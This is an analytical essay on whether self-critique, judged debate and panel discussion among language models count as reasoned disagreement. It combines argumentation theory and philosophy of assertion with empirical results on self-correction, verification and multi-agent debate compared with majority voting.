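An advocate assigned to argue one side may believe the opposite. The exchange can still count as reasoned disagreement, because Walton treats a commitment as something others can infer from what a speaker says and does, not as a state of mind. But if a developer always tells one model to attack the answer, it will object whether the answer is right or wrong, so the judge can learn only from the content of the objection. When the critic is free to agree, as in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, its decision to object is also some evidence that the answer is wrong.

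Assigned advocates also can't give up their side when their defence fails, so they break the rule on conclusions. Walton separates debate from critical discussion because debaters aim to persuade a third party, and an argument can persuade someone without being very rational. A judged debate between assigned advocates is therefore reasoned disagreement only if the judge's verdict depends on the reasons.

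Two samples from one model may also not represent two positions at all. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) argues that refuting a claim requires someone to hold and press a counter-position, and that closely related samples from a single model don't provide one. An experiment in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) suggests that this goes too far. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A sample that has reasoned its way to $3.9 million can therefore hold a position that another sample does not share. But Chang and Chang are right to worry about the range of objections. If no sample mentions the e-book licences, that objection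 will not come up, and even a perfectly reasoned exchange can miss the error.

A participant who never changes position may be stubborn or may be right. Krabbe thinks people who never retract anything, even when they face cogent arguments, hardly count as reasonable. But a copy that begins with the correct total and all four items may never face a cogent argument, and then we can't tell from one transcript how it would have responded to one. Even an unanswered objection is not always a reason to change position. Most people can't refute every clever argument for a flat Earth on the spot, but they are right to keep believing the Earth is round. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) proposes this kind of resistance as a sign that a belief is central to an agent's thinking. The rule on conclusions is too strict here, because a person may have good evidence that never came up in the discussion.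 Someone who replies "I can't answer that, but the accounts outweigh it" has addressed the objection, and the exchange can continue.

Suppose instead that a copy has the correct $4.2 million, reads two answers of $3.9 million, and switches because it is outnumbered. This is consistency filtering, and would be even if the majority were right. Musi and colleagues accuse language models of the *ad populum* fallacy, which treats popularity as truth. They mean the popularity of ideas in the training data, but the charge also applies to a copy that adopts its panel's majority answer because it is the majority answer.

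The number of copies that agree can be a good reason to accept an answer if they reached it independently. One participant might point out that three copies worked out the total separately and all got $3.9 million. Another might object that all three are copies of the same model and read the same incomplete list. If the outcome depends on whether that objection holds up, the copies are having a reasoned disagreement about how strongly the matching answers count as evidence.

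A proof checker such as Lean, which tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from fixed rules, fits neither definition. It is not a consistency filter, because it rejects specific steps based only on their content and would accept a valid replacement. It also doesn't offer reasoned disagreement, since it has no prior position on the theorem and gives no argument that the writer of the proof could rebut. It performs verification, which is more reliable than filtering or discussion when people can state a problem formally. However, a rejected step does not show that the theorem is false, since another proof may succeed.

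### Does disagreement need beliefs or commitments?

The five conditions concern what participants write and what effect it has. Some philosophers would object that models don't disagree, whatever they write, because disagreement requires parties who hold positions and are accountable for them.

One source of this view is Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994), which describes language as a "game of giving and asking for reasons". People who assert something commit themselves to it, and others keep score of each speaker's commitments and whether the speaker is entitled to them. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies this to language models and concludes that they only generate candidate moves, while people determine whether a move is correct and whether anyone is entitled to it. It argues that keeping score requires taking part in a practice whose participants hold one another to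 account.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, make the requirement more exact. They argue that assertion is a social practice with norms, so only something that others can sanction for breaking those norms can assert anything. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out what a sanction involves on this account. Listeners must track the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. People can track how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make a model sensitive to their assessments. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current models are conscious or care about anything, so losing credibility cannot be bad for them.

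Their example is a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After a certain number of presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to criticism, but nobody would say it makes assertions.

The best reply is that the thermometer responds to the number of complaints, not to reasons. A press from someone who misread the display counts as much as one from someone with a better instrument. The example therefore doesn't show that disagreement requires more than responsiveness to reasons. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that a device able to tell good complaints from bad would still have nothing to lose. That may well settle whether the device asserts anything, but someone looking for errors in a budget mainly needs good complaints to have an effect and bad ones to have none.

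Another argument against disagreement between models is that asserting something seems to require at least the capacity to believe or disbelieve it, and many philosophers doubt that models have this capacity. Smolin and Wilder tested how far attributing beliefs to models helps to predict what they do. They gave nine models cases about screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf and the results of social-science experiments, with 16 questions and decisions about each case. From some of a model's responses, they inferred a single number for how strongly it believed, say, that a certain player was the werewolf. For highly capable models, that number predicted the order of the other responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

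Weaker models were less coherent and often required a higher probability before acting when the same choice was framed as a bet. These effects were largely absent in the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all this and still deny that the number is a belief. Their main tests also used single judgments, so they don't show whether the number changes for good reasons when someone objects.

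Those who think responsiveness is enough can draw on argumentation theory. Pragma-dialectics, the school of van Eemeren and Grootendorst, treats accepting and disagreeing as public commitments, according to *Putting Pragma-Dialectics into Practice*, and Walton likewise separates commitment from belief. Williams and Bayne add that advanced chatbots already do much of what people expect from someone who makes an assertion. The chatbots defend and explain their claims, mostly avoid contradicting them immediately, and retract them when they turn out to lack support. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever recommend adjusting theories of assertion so that they no longer depend on features peculiar to humans. Williams and Bayne object that nobody has yet worked out such a theory or shown that it would be better than the existing ones. They prefer a middle category, "proto-assertion",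 based on how the ability to assert develops.

Other philosophers try to avoid the choice by assigning the assertions to people. Williams and Bayne discuss a comparison by Philip Nickel, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks, but he is responsible for the request. This approach works badly for judged debate, because if both debaters speak for the developer, the developer asserts both that the town spends $4.2 million and that it spends $3.9 million. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) avoids this problem by treating a chatbot's output as literally meaningless but meaningful within a kind of make-believe that people can still learn about the world from. A debate between models would then resemble a debate in a play, where the characters' arguments can be good even though the actors assert nothing.

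Responsiveness is therefore a sufficient test of whether a procedure finds errors through reasons. Having something at stake matters more for making concessions binding. People stick to what they have conceded partly because they lose credibility if they go back on it. A model faces no such loss, and its concession has no further effect once the text containing it drops out of the prompt. Software can supply part of what is missing by keeping a commitment store as a list and rejecting any later statement that conflicts with one on the list, unless the model first withdraws the listed statement. The rules in Hamblin's games also bind speakers whatever their motives.

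A defender of Brandom's view can reply that someone still has to decide what counts as a conflict or a fair withdrawal. A judge model can make those decisions, and an experimenter can measure how well it makes them, but it is unclear who would be responsible for its mistakes. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that responsibility for what a chatbot says seems to belong to the chatbot. That leaves a choice between denying that chatbots speak at all and broadening what people mean by responsibility.

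## Self-critique: a model examines its own answer

Self-critique is the simplest of the three procedures, and the one where it is least clear that anyone disagrees.

*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) divides self-refinement into three jobs: a generator writes the answer, a critic writes feedback, and a reviser writes the new version. In plain self-critique, one model does all three with different prompts. Yang and colleagues used models of different sizes for each job to find out which job matters most.

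In one example, the task is to schedule two meetings. Ronald is free from 9:30 to 11:30 and needs 75 minutes, and Nancy is free from 11:15 to 12:00 and needs 30. The generator scheduled Ronald from 9:30 to 10:30 and Nancy from 10:50 to 11:20. A critic model with 0.6 billion parameters detected that Ronald's meeting was too short. A critic with 32 billion parameters also detected that Nancy was not free at 10:50. A reviser that fixed only the error the smaller critic found would still produce an impossible schedule.

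### Detecting, locating and correcting an error

A critique can fail in three ways. The model may not notice the error, it may blame the wrong part of the answer, or it may find the error but be unable to correct it. In the library example, noticing the mismatch takes one sum. Working out that the list is wrong, rather than the total, is harder, and correcting the list requires knowing about the e-book licences.

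*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested whether three older models could recognise and correct their own errors, using 346 wrong solutions they had written to grade-school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 82% of its errors but corrected only 27%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% but corrected 29%. Haiku therefore often produced the right answer without recognising that its first answer was wrong, probably because it solved the problem again from the start.

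Li had the models name the faulty step and then revise with that hint, but didn't score how well they located their errors. The hint cut GPT-3.5's correction rate from 27% to 15% and Haiku's from 29% to 13%, perhaps because it often pointed to the wrong step. DeepSeek-Chat did slightly better with its hints, correcting 8 of its 30 errors instead of 5. Li tested only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have had a perfect detection score, and the results can't show how many right answers the models would have changed to wrong ones under the same prompts.

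The best recent models can nearly always act on a critique when it is exact. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, had models write short texts under strict rules, such as an exact word count or a required word in a certain position. A program then reported every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, compared with 17.4% for the small Qwen3 1.7B. Adding words to reach a target is easier than repairing an argument, but these results suggest that strong models have more trouble finding their errors than correcting errors that have been pointed out exactly.

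### Repairs and damage

Revision can also spoil an answer that was right. Let a be the model's accuracy before revision. The fix rate r is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the break rate b is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − a)r − ab.

Suppose a model's initial accuracy (a) is 70%, and on review it fixes 20% of its wrong answers (r) and breaks 10% of its right ones (b). Out of 100 answers, it fixes 6 of the 30 wrong ones and breaks 7 of the 70 right ones. Accuracy falls to 69%, even though the fix rate is twice the break rate. Accuracy improves only if b is below (1 − a)r/a, which is about 8.6% here. For a model that starts at 95% accuracy with the same fix rate, the limit is about 1%. The same calculation applies whenever a model reconsiders its answers alone, including in the no-peer controls of discussion studies.

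In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured both kinds of change in 29 open-weight models, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The tests were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ. The break-even rates below are calculated from Zhang's counts.

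| Model and test | Right before revision | Fix rate | Break rate | Break-even break rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | none | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 12.4% | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 4.2% | −1.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 2.2% | −0.3 |

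The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The 8B model started with so few right answers that its accuracy would have risen even if it had changed all of them to wrong ones. The 70B model changed only about one in 18 of its right answers to a wrong one, but it had so many right answers that its accuracy still fell. The 8B model's large gain may also be due more to a poor first attempt than to a good critique, since a second pass gives a model more room to work through the arithmetic.

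The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least under the neutral one. The more forcefully an instruction encouraged switching, the wider the gap between the number of correct answers the models made wrong and the number of wrong answers they corrected.

Zhang trained classifiers to predict when revision would help, using signals in the first answer such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but using the classifier left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't show whether every classifier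 was tested on data separate from the data used to tune it.

### Checking can be easier than answering

The argument for self-critique assumes that checking an answer is often easier than producing it, and that a model asked to check will actually do so. Saunders and colleagues offered some early support in 2022, when they found that their larger models were better at criticising their own summaries and could use the critiques to improve them.

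Whether checking an answer is easier than producing it depends on the task. Solving a Sudoku can take a long search, but checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated digits and comparing the grid with the original clues. There is no such obvious shortcut for checking the product of two matrices. Many factual questions are also no easier to check than to answer, because someone who doesn't know the capital of a country can't tell whether a plausible answer is right.

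In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied this with 37 open models on nine tests. A model acting as verifier labelled solutions correct or incorrect, and the researchers calculated how much accuracy would rise if a solver kept trying until the verifier accepted a solution. Suppose a solver is right 70% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, the verifier accepts 63 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 84% of accepted solutions are right, a gain of 14 points. If it also accepted 90% of wrong solutions, there would be no gain.

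Gains were larger on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics problems than on tests of factual or scientific knowledge. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) likewise reports the most consistent improvements on tasks whose answers are easy to verify. The first premise therefore holds for only some tasks.

In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) provide the clearest evidence that asking a model to check can bring out an ability it doesn't use while answering. They took 91 short US tax cases and created 108 variants with contradictory facts. In one, Alice and Bob file their taxes jointly according to one sentence and separately according to another. Six models had to return the tax due, or a null value if the facts didn't determine it. In a separate call, the same models had to report whether any facts were missing or contradictory, without calculating anything.

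Four of the models, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, calculated the tax correctly in about 90% or more of the original cases. When an added sentence made the facts contradictory, they declined to answer at most 15% of the time and gave the answer to the original case 63% to 76% of the time. Yet when asked separately to check the facts, they flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. For example, GPT-5 mini calculated $6,621 for Alice despite the conflict over how she filed, then described that conflict correctly in the separate check.

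By contrast, when Sadowski and Chudziak removed a necessary figure, such as Alice's income, the models almost never returned the original answer. A model can't complete the calculation without the missing number, but if it has two contradictory values, it can proceed with either.

The researchers then combined the two calls, withholding the tax figure whenever the check reported a contradiction. The share of contradictory cases in which the four accurate models gave the original answer fell to between 11% and 15%. False alarms lowered their accuracy on the original cases by at most 5.1 points. Running the calculation three times and looking for disagreement would have caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions. That comparison is less fair because most of the models ran with the usual randomness turned off.

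This combination is a sensible consistency filter. Nothing in the text shows whether Alice and Bob filed jointly, so withholding the answer is better than choosing one version. However, the check did not work well as a general test of the cases, because it reported missing facts in about 80% of the original ones, often because a strict reader could ask for details such as age or deductions. It also examined the facts the user supplied rather than the model's reasoning, so although it shows that models can notice conflicts in a question, it doesn't show that they can find their own mistakes.

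A critique loop can do harm even when an answer is easy to check. In the Game of 24, players combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, and anyone can check a solution by redoing the arithmetic. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a standard critique loop called Self-Refine on this game. It raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from 17% to 34%, but lowered that of DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, from 85% to 52%. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1 corrected a third of its wrong answers but replaced 45% of its right answers with wrong ones. Redoing the arithmetic would have confirmed all of those right answers, so the loop apparently didn't use this check reliably.

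Wan and colleagues got better results by replacing the critique with a summary. The model restates the problem's type, variables and constraints, then uses that summary to solve the problem again. With this method, DeepSeek-R1 reached 86% on the Game of 24, and GPT-4o mini went from 39% to 88%. Some of the improvement people credit to self-critique may therefore come from trying again with a better description of the task.

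### The critic shares the author's errors

The main argument against self-critique is that a model's critiques come from the same parameters as its answers, so whatever caused an error may also hide it. Early tests supported this concern. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes got worse. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion. According to Song's summary in *Cross-Context Review* (2026), no earlier work had shown successful self-correction with feedback from prompted models, except on tasks unusually well suited to it.

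Newer models show the same bias. Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from verifying their own solutions, more from verifying those of other models in the same family, and most from verifying those of models in other families. Verifiers accepted a solver's wrong solutions more often when the solver's solutions were more similar to their own. Models that were more accurate solvers were also more likely to accept their own wrong solutions.

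A model may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because it doesn't use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these cases by putting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. In the simplest example, the error is that 1 + 1 makes 3. The model corrected this when it came from the user, but ended its own reply without correcting it there.

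Tsui calls the difference the "self-correction blind spot" and defines it as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

A model that recovers from 60% of errors in the user's message but 21% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot for 14 open models without training in long reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

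These models usually had the knowledge they needed. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which mostly show polished answers. In several common collections, at least half the examples contain no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. Training Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 reasoning examples that included corrections cut its blind spot by 76%.

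The blind spot isn't total, and it may depend on the set-up. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, also planted errors in the reasoning of open models and found that the models often corrected these errors, sometimes without mentioning them.

More importantly, planted errors differ from the ones models make themselves. When Tsui took errors that models had made and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Hiding who wrote the text helped a little, but the models may not have known enough to correct the rest. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a model's own feedback can't identify information the model lacks.

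The simplest way to keep a model from seeing that it wrote an answer is to paste the answer into a new session. Song tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, which had produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors a review finds with the share of its reports that match a planted error. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, too close to the new-session score to tell which is better.

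In the first version of the paper, Song claimed that a fresh session also beat a single review, but withdrew the claim after a later check showed that the advantage came from one of three runs. The fresh sessions produced reviews in English and the original ones in Korean, which further weakens the comparison. On this evidence, a user who wants a second review is better off starting a new session for it. Even so, fresh reviews found only 27% of the planted errors, and fewer than a third of the problems they reported matched a planted error.

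### Training a model to check itself

Most of these experiments prompt models that were not specifically trained for the task. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to criticise its own mathematical proofs. Before this training, the model tended to declare its proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

Shao and colleagues first trained the verifier. Mathematicians scored proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the verifier received more reward the closer its score came to theirs. But a verifier could give a bad proof the right score while reporting flaws that didn't exist. The researchers therefore trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. Including its rating in the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as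 rated by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate.

They then trained the proof writer to produce a proof followed by an analysis of it. As long as the output has the right format, the reward is

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score × quality of the self-analysis).

A fatally flawed proof scores 0.24 if the model describes its flaws accurately and 0 if the model claims the proof is perfect. A complete proof with an accurate analysis scores 1. The model therefore scores higher by admitting a mistake than by hiding it, and highest by fixing the mistake before it finishes.

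After training, the verifier rated the model's proofs higher as the model reread and revised them over as many as eight rounds. In a larger effort, the model started with 64 proofs per problem, wrote 64 analyses of each, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Human experts gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The result shows that one model can both write and usefully criticise difficult proofs, though AI has since gone much further in mathematics.

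It also partly answers the objection about shared errors. The same parameters produced the model's proofs and its critiques, but mathematicians' judgments of what counts as a flaw had shaped those parameters. Most subjects lack such clear standards and such a supply of expert grades.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, often check their work without being asked to. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek-R1 family's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These built-in checks may be why Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained almost nothing from another round of self-verification. Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models.

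Much of this checking leaves the answer unchanged. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 reasoning traces from each of eight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b, on mathematics problems. After a model first reached a possible answer, more than 90% of the later passages merely confirmed it, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The extra reasoning took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

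Training on such passages unexpectedly helped models mainly by improving their first answers. When Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on traces with six candidate answers instead of one, accuracy rose by about 4 points, of which only 0.3 came from later corrections. Their method doesn't count mistakes that a model catches before it reaches any answer, so it probably understates how much checking helps.

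Reasoning models also recover from planted errors more often than from their own. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four small and mid-sized open models. On grade-school problems, three models based on DeepSeek-R1 still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, even though their written reasoning ended with a wrong one. When the reasoning went wrong without interference on the same test, the final answer was right in only about 5% to 11% of cases, by the paper's counts.

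### Which conditions self-critique can meet

A good critique can meet the first two conditions for reasoned disagreement, because it expresses doubt about the answer and raises a specific objection to it. Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier encourages such objections by penalising invented flaws. But when a model only confirms its answer, as in most of the passages Kang and colleagues studied, there is no conflict to discuss.

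The third condition requires a reply to the objection. In the standard loop, the reviser can accept an objection and correct the answer, but there is no separate step for rebutting a bad objection and, unlike in judged debate, no judge to assess the rebuttal. A developer could ask the reviser to accept or reject each objection and explain why, which might reduce the number of right answers that revision makes wrong.

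Some evidence supports the fourth condition, that the outcome depends on reasons. When Yang and colleagues removed the critique and had the reviser try again without it, scores fell by about 5 to 11 points on the four tests scored in percentages. In *CriticGen* (2026), a small model learned to score an answer, give reasons, suggest changes and rewrite it. Leaving the reasons out of its training cut the share of successful rewrites from 73.5% to 60.5%.

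Neither result shows that a good objection works better than an equally fluent bad one. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the size of the critic mattered much less than the size of the reviser, so much of the benefit may come from having any critique at all. In the silent recoveries that Phan and colleagues observed, the model reaches the right answer without stating an objection, so a reader has no reasons to assess.

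Self-critique is weakest on the fifth condition, that a speaker must stand by earlier concessions. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, failing models often resubmitted an exact copy of a draft that the program had already rejected, even though the rejection was still in the prompt. Software can block an exact repeat, but not a draft that makes the same mistake in different words.

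## Panel discussion compared with a simple vote

In self-critique, every objection comes from the model that gave the answer. A panel discussion adds models that may have reached a different answer and can identify what the first one missed. But a panel also produces several answers, and choosing the most common one may be enough to find the right answer without any discussion.

In a panel discussion, N participants first answer separately. In each of T rounds, they read one another's latest answers and all revise their own at the same time. A vote on the final answers then decides the panel's answer.

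In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) told participants to use the others' opinions "carefully as additional advice", but didn't ask them for objections, so a participant could change its answer without giving a reason. They also tested a sparse version, in which participants read only some of the others' responses, and a centralised version, in which one participant read all the responses and wrote the updated answer.

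With T = 0, the procedure is a majority vote on the first answers, so that vote is the right comparison. A panel may beat a single model only because it has more answers, since a majority of independent voters can be more reliable than any one of them. Suppose two of three copies give the correct $4.2 million for the library budget at first, and all three give it after discussion. A majority vote on the first answers would also have been correct.

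*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the difference in accuracy between discussion and a vote into three parts. Discussion can rescue a right answer that was outvoted, find a right answer that no participant had at first, or spoil an answer that the vote got right. Suppose that out of 100 questions, the vote gets 75 right, the right answer is outvoted on 10, and no participant has it on the other 15. If discussion rescues 4 of the 10, finds 1 of the 15 and spoils 3 of the 75, it gets 4 + 1 − 3 = 2 more questions right than the vote.

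### Results on seven tests

Choi and colleagues ran panels of five copies on seven tests covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, everyday reasoning and judging which of two texts is more helpful or less harmful. They tried each of the three versions with two, three and five rounds, using two small models from 2024.

| Model | One copy | Best discussion variant | Vote without discussion |
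|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The vote did better than discussion, even though the comparison favoured discussion in two ways. The table shows the best of nine discussion variants, chosen after the results were known. Discussion also used more computation, because five copies that each answer and then revise twice write 15 responses, while the vote needs five.

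However, the vote's lead with Qwen came entirely from the arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99% and the best discussion variant scored 76%. On the other six tests, the vote averaged 73.2% and discussion 73.4%. The arithmetic questions were 100 sums of the form a + b × c + d − e ÷ f. A single copy got 81% of them right. Reading the others' work apparently made the copies worse, since their average accuracy was only 54% after one round in which every copy read all the others. With Llama, by contrast, the vote beat the best discussion variant on six of the seven tests.

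Larger models gave similar results. With Qwen2.5-32B on two tests and GPT-4 on four, the vote and the best discussion variant always scored within a point of each other.

Some of the earlier evidence for discussion may reflect how software extracted the answers. On school mathematics problems, a program has to find the final number in the text of each response. Choi and colleagues found that discussion scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0% when they used the extraction method of Du and colleagues. When they required every response to end with the answer in a fixed format, the vote scored 94.0% and discussion 88.7%.

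### Why expected belief stays the same

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a theorem. They represent a participant's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. If a participant puts a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, its belief in the right answer is 3/5, which is also its chance of giving that answer. Each answer it reads from another participant adds 1 to that answer's weight.

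Now it reads the answer of a like-minded peer, which also has a 0.6 chance of being right. If the peer is right, the weights become 4 and 2, and belief rises to 0.667. If the peer is wrong, they become 3 and 3, and belief falls to 0.5. The expected belief is

0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6,

exactly where it started.

The same holds for any weights and any number of peers. If the weights add up to A and the participant's belief in the right answer is p, the weight on that answer is Ap. Suppose it reads n answers, each with an average chance p of being right. The expected number of right answers among them is np, so its expected new belief is

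(Ap + np) / (A + n) = p.

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Belief can move in either direction in a particular discussion, but on average it doesn't move towards the truth. The theorem requires that the answers a participant reads come from participants whose average belief equals its own. Identical copies that all read one another's answers meet this condition. A weak model and a stronger one that read each other's answers don't meet it. The weak model's belief in the right answer would tend to rise, and the stronger model's would tend to fall.

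The final vote can become less accurate even when expected belief stays the same, because participants that have read the same answers no longer make independent errors. For example, if three copies each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, each is right 60% of the time, and a majority vote on their first answers is right 64.8% of the time. If each copy then adds all three first answers, including its own, to its weights and answers again, it is still right 60% of the time, but the vote is right only 64.2% of the time.

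### The missing reasons

In the theorem, participants count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so the theorem describes a consistency filter. Because it assumes that reasons have no effect, it can't show that they have no effect in real discussions.

A discussion in which participants only count answers is still a useful baseline. There is no reason to expect it to improve their beliefs, so any improvement has to come from something that favours the right answer. Zhao and colleagues work out how strongly it must do so. If reading the arguments adds weight beyond that from counting answers, a participant's expected belief in the right answer rises only if that answer's share of the added weight is larger than the participant's present belief in it.

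In the example, the participant's belief in the right answer starts at 0.6, or 3/5. If the arguments add one unit of weight and 80% of it goes to the right answer, belief rises to 3.8/6, or 0.633. If the arguments are equally persuasive on both sides, belief falls to 3.5/6, or 0.583. A participant that is already more likely right than wrong therefore improves only if the arguments clearly favour the right answer, and hearing equally persuasive arguments for both sides makes it worse.

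*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), another reply to the theorem, attaches confidence scores to participants' answers. Expected belief then rises if confidence tends to be higher when an answer is right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each participant's private critique of what it has read, which raises expected belief if training has made these critiques favour the truth. Like the original theorem, both results depend on conditions, and experiments must test whether real models meet them. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, reasons still influenced two small models' choices after the answers were removed.

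As evidence for the theorem, Choi and colleagues report that the copies' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round. This held in most of their tests, but on formal logic the Qwen copies' accuracy fell in every round, from 49.4% after the first to 40.5% after the fifth, which is not what the theorem predicts. Flat accuracy is also weak evidence that participants ignore reasons, because good and bad arguments could cancel each other out.

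Choi and colleagues also tried to steer the discussion towards correct answers. When they used the answer key to lock in each correct answer once a copy gave it, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. Without an answer key, they let copies keep any answer that matched the majority, or had them adopt the majority answer 30% of the time. This brought Qwen's average to about 76%, still slightly below the simple vote.

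### Large gains on logic puzzles

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) reports much larger gains from discussion. Its puzzles involve knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. In one puzzle, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, and Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth. Two more players also make statements. The task is to work out everyone's role from all the statements and a hint that there is exactly one spy.

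Teams usually had three models, including small 2025 models such as GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each model first proposed a full solution. The team then discussed the players one at a time. For each player, every model said which of the others it agreed or disagreed with and why, then wrote a new full solution. At the end, the models voted on each player's role, and GPT-5 broke any ties.

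| Number of players | Group right before discussion | Group right after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 69% |
| 6 | 6% | 47% |
| 8 | 3% | 36% |

The first column is a weak baseline. On the four-player puzzles, the models were individually right 35% of the time before discussion, about twice as often as the group, evidently because the weaker members outvoted the stronger ones. The best member's first answer would have been right at least 35% of the time, but 69% is still far above that.

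The main problem with the comparison is that discussion also gave the models many more attempts. In a four-player puzzle, each model wrote a first proposal, two responses for each player and a final solution, ten responses in all. In an eight-player puzzle, it wrote 18. A model working alone might improve a great deal over ten attempts, especially on a logic puzzle, where it can test a proposed solution against every statement. A no-peer control would measure this by giving each model the same number of attempts without showing it the others' answers, but Wu and colleagues didn't run one. GPT-5's tie-breaking may also have added to the gains. The results therefore show that the whole procedure works, but not how much of the improvement came from discussion.

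They also found that going through all the players a second time made no significant difference to accuracy. This result is relevant to the question but doesn't settle it, because by then neither more attempts nor more discussion was evidently still helping.

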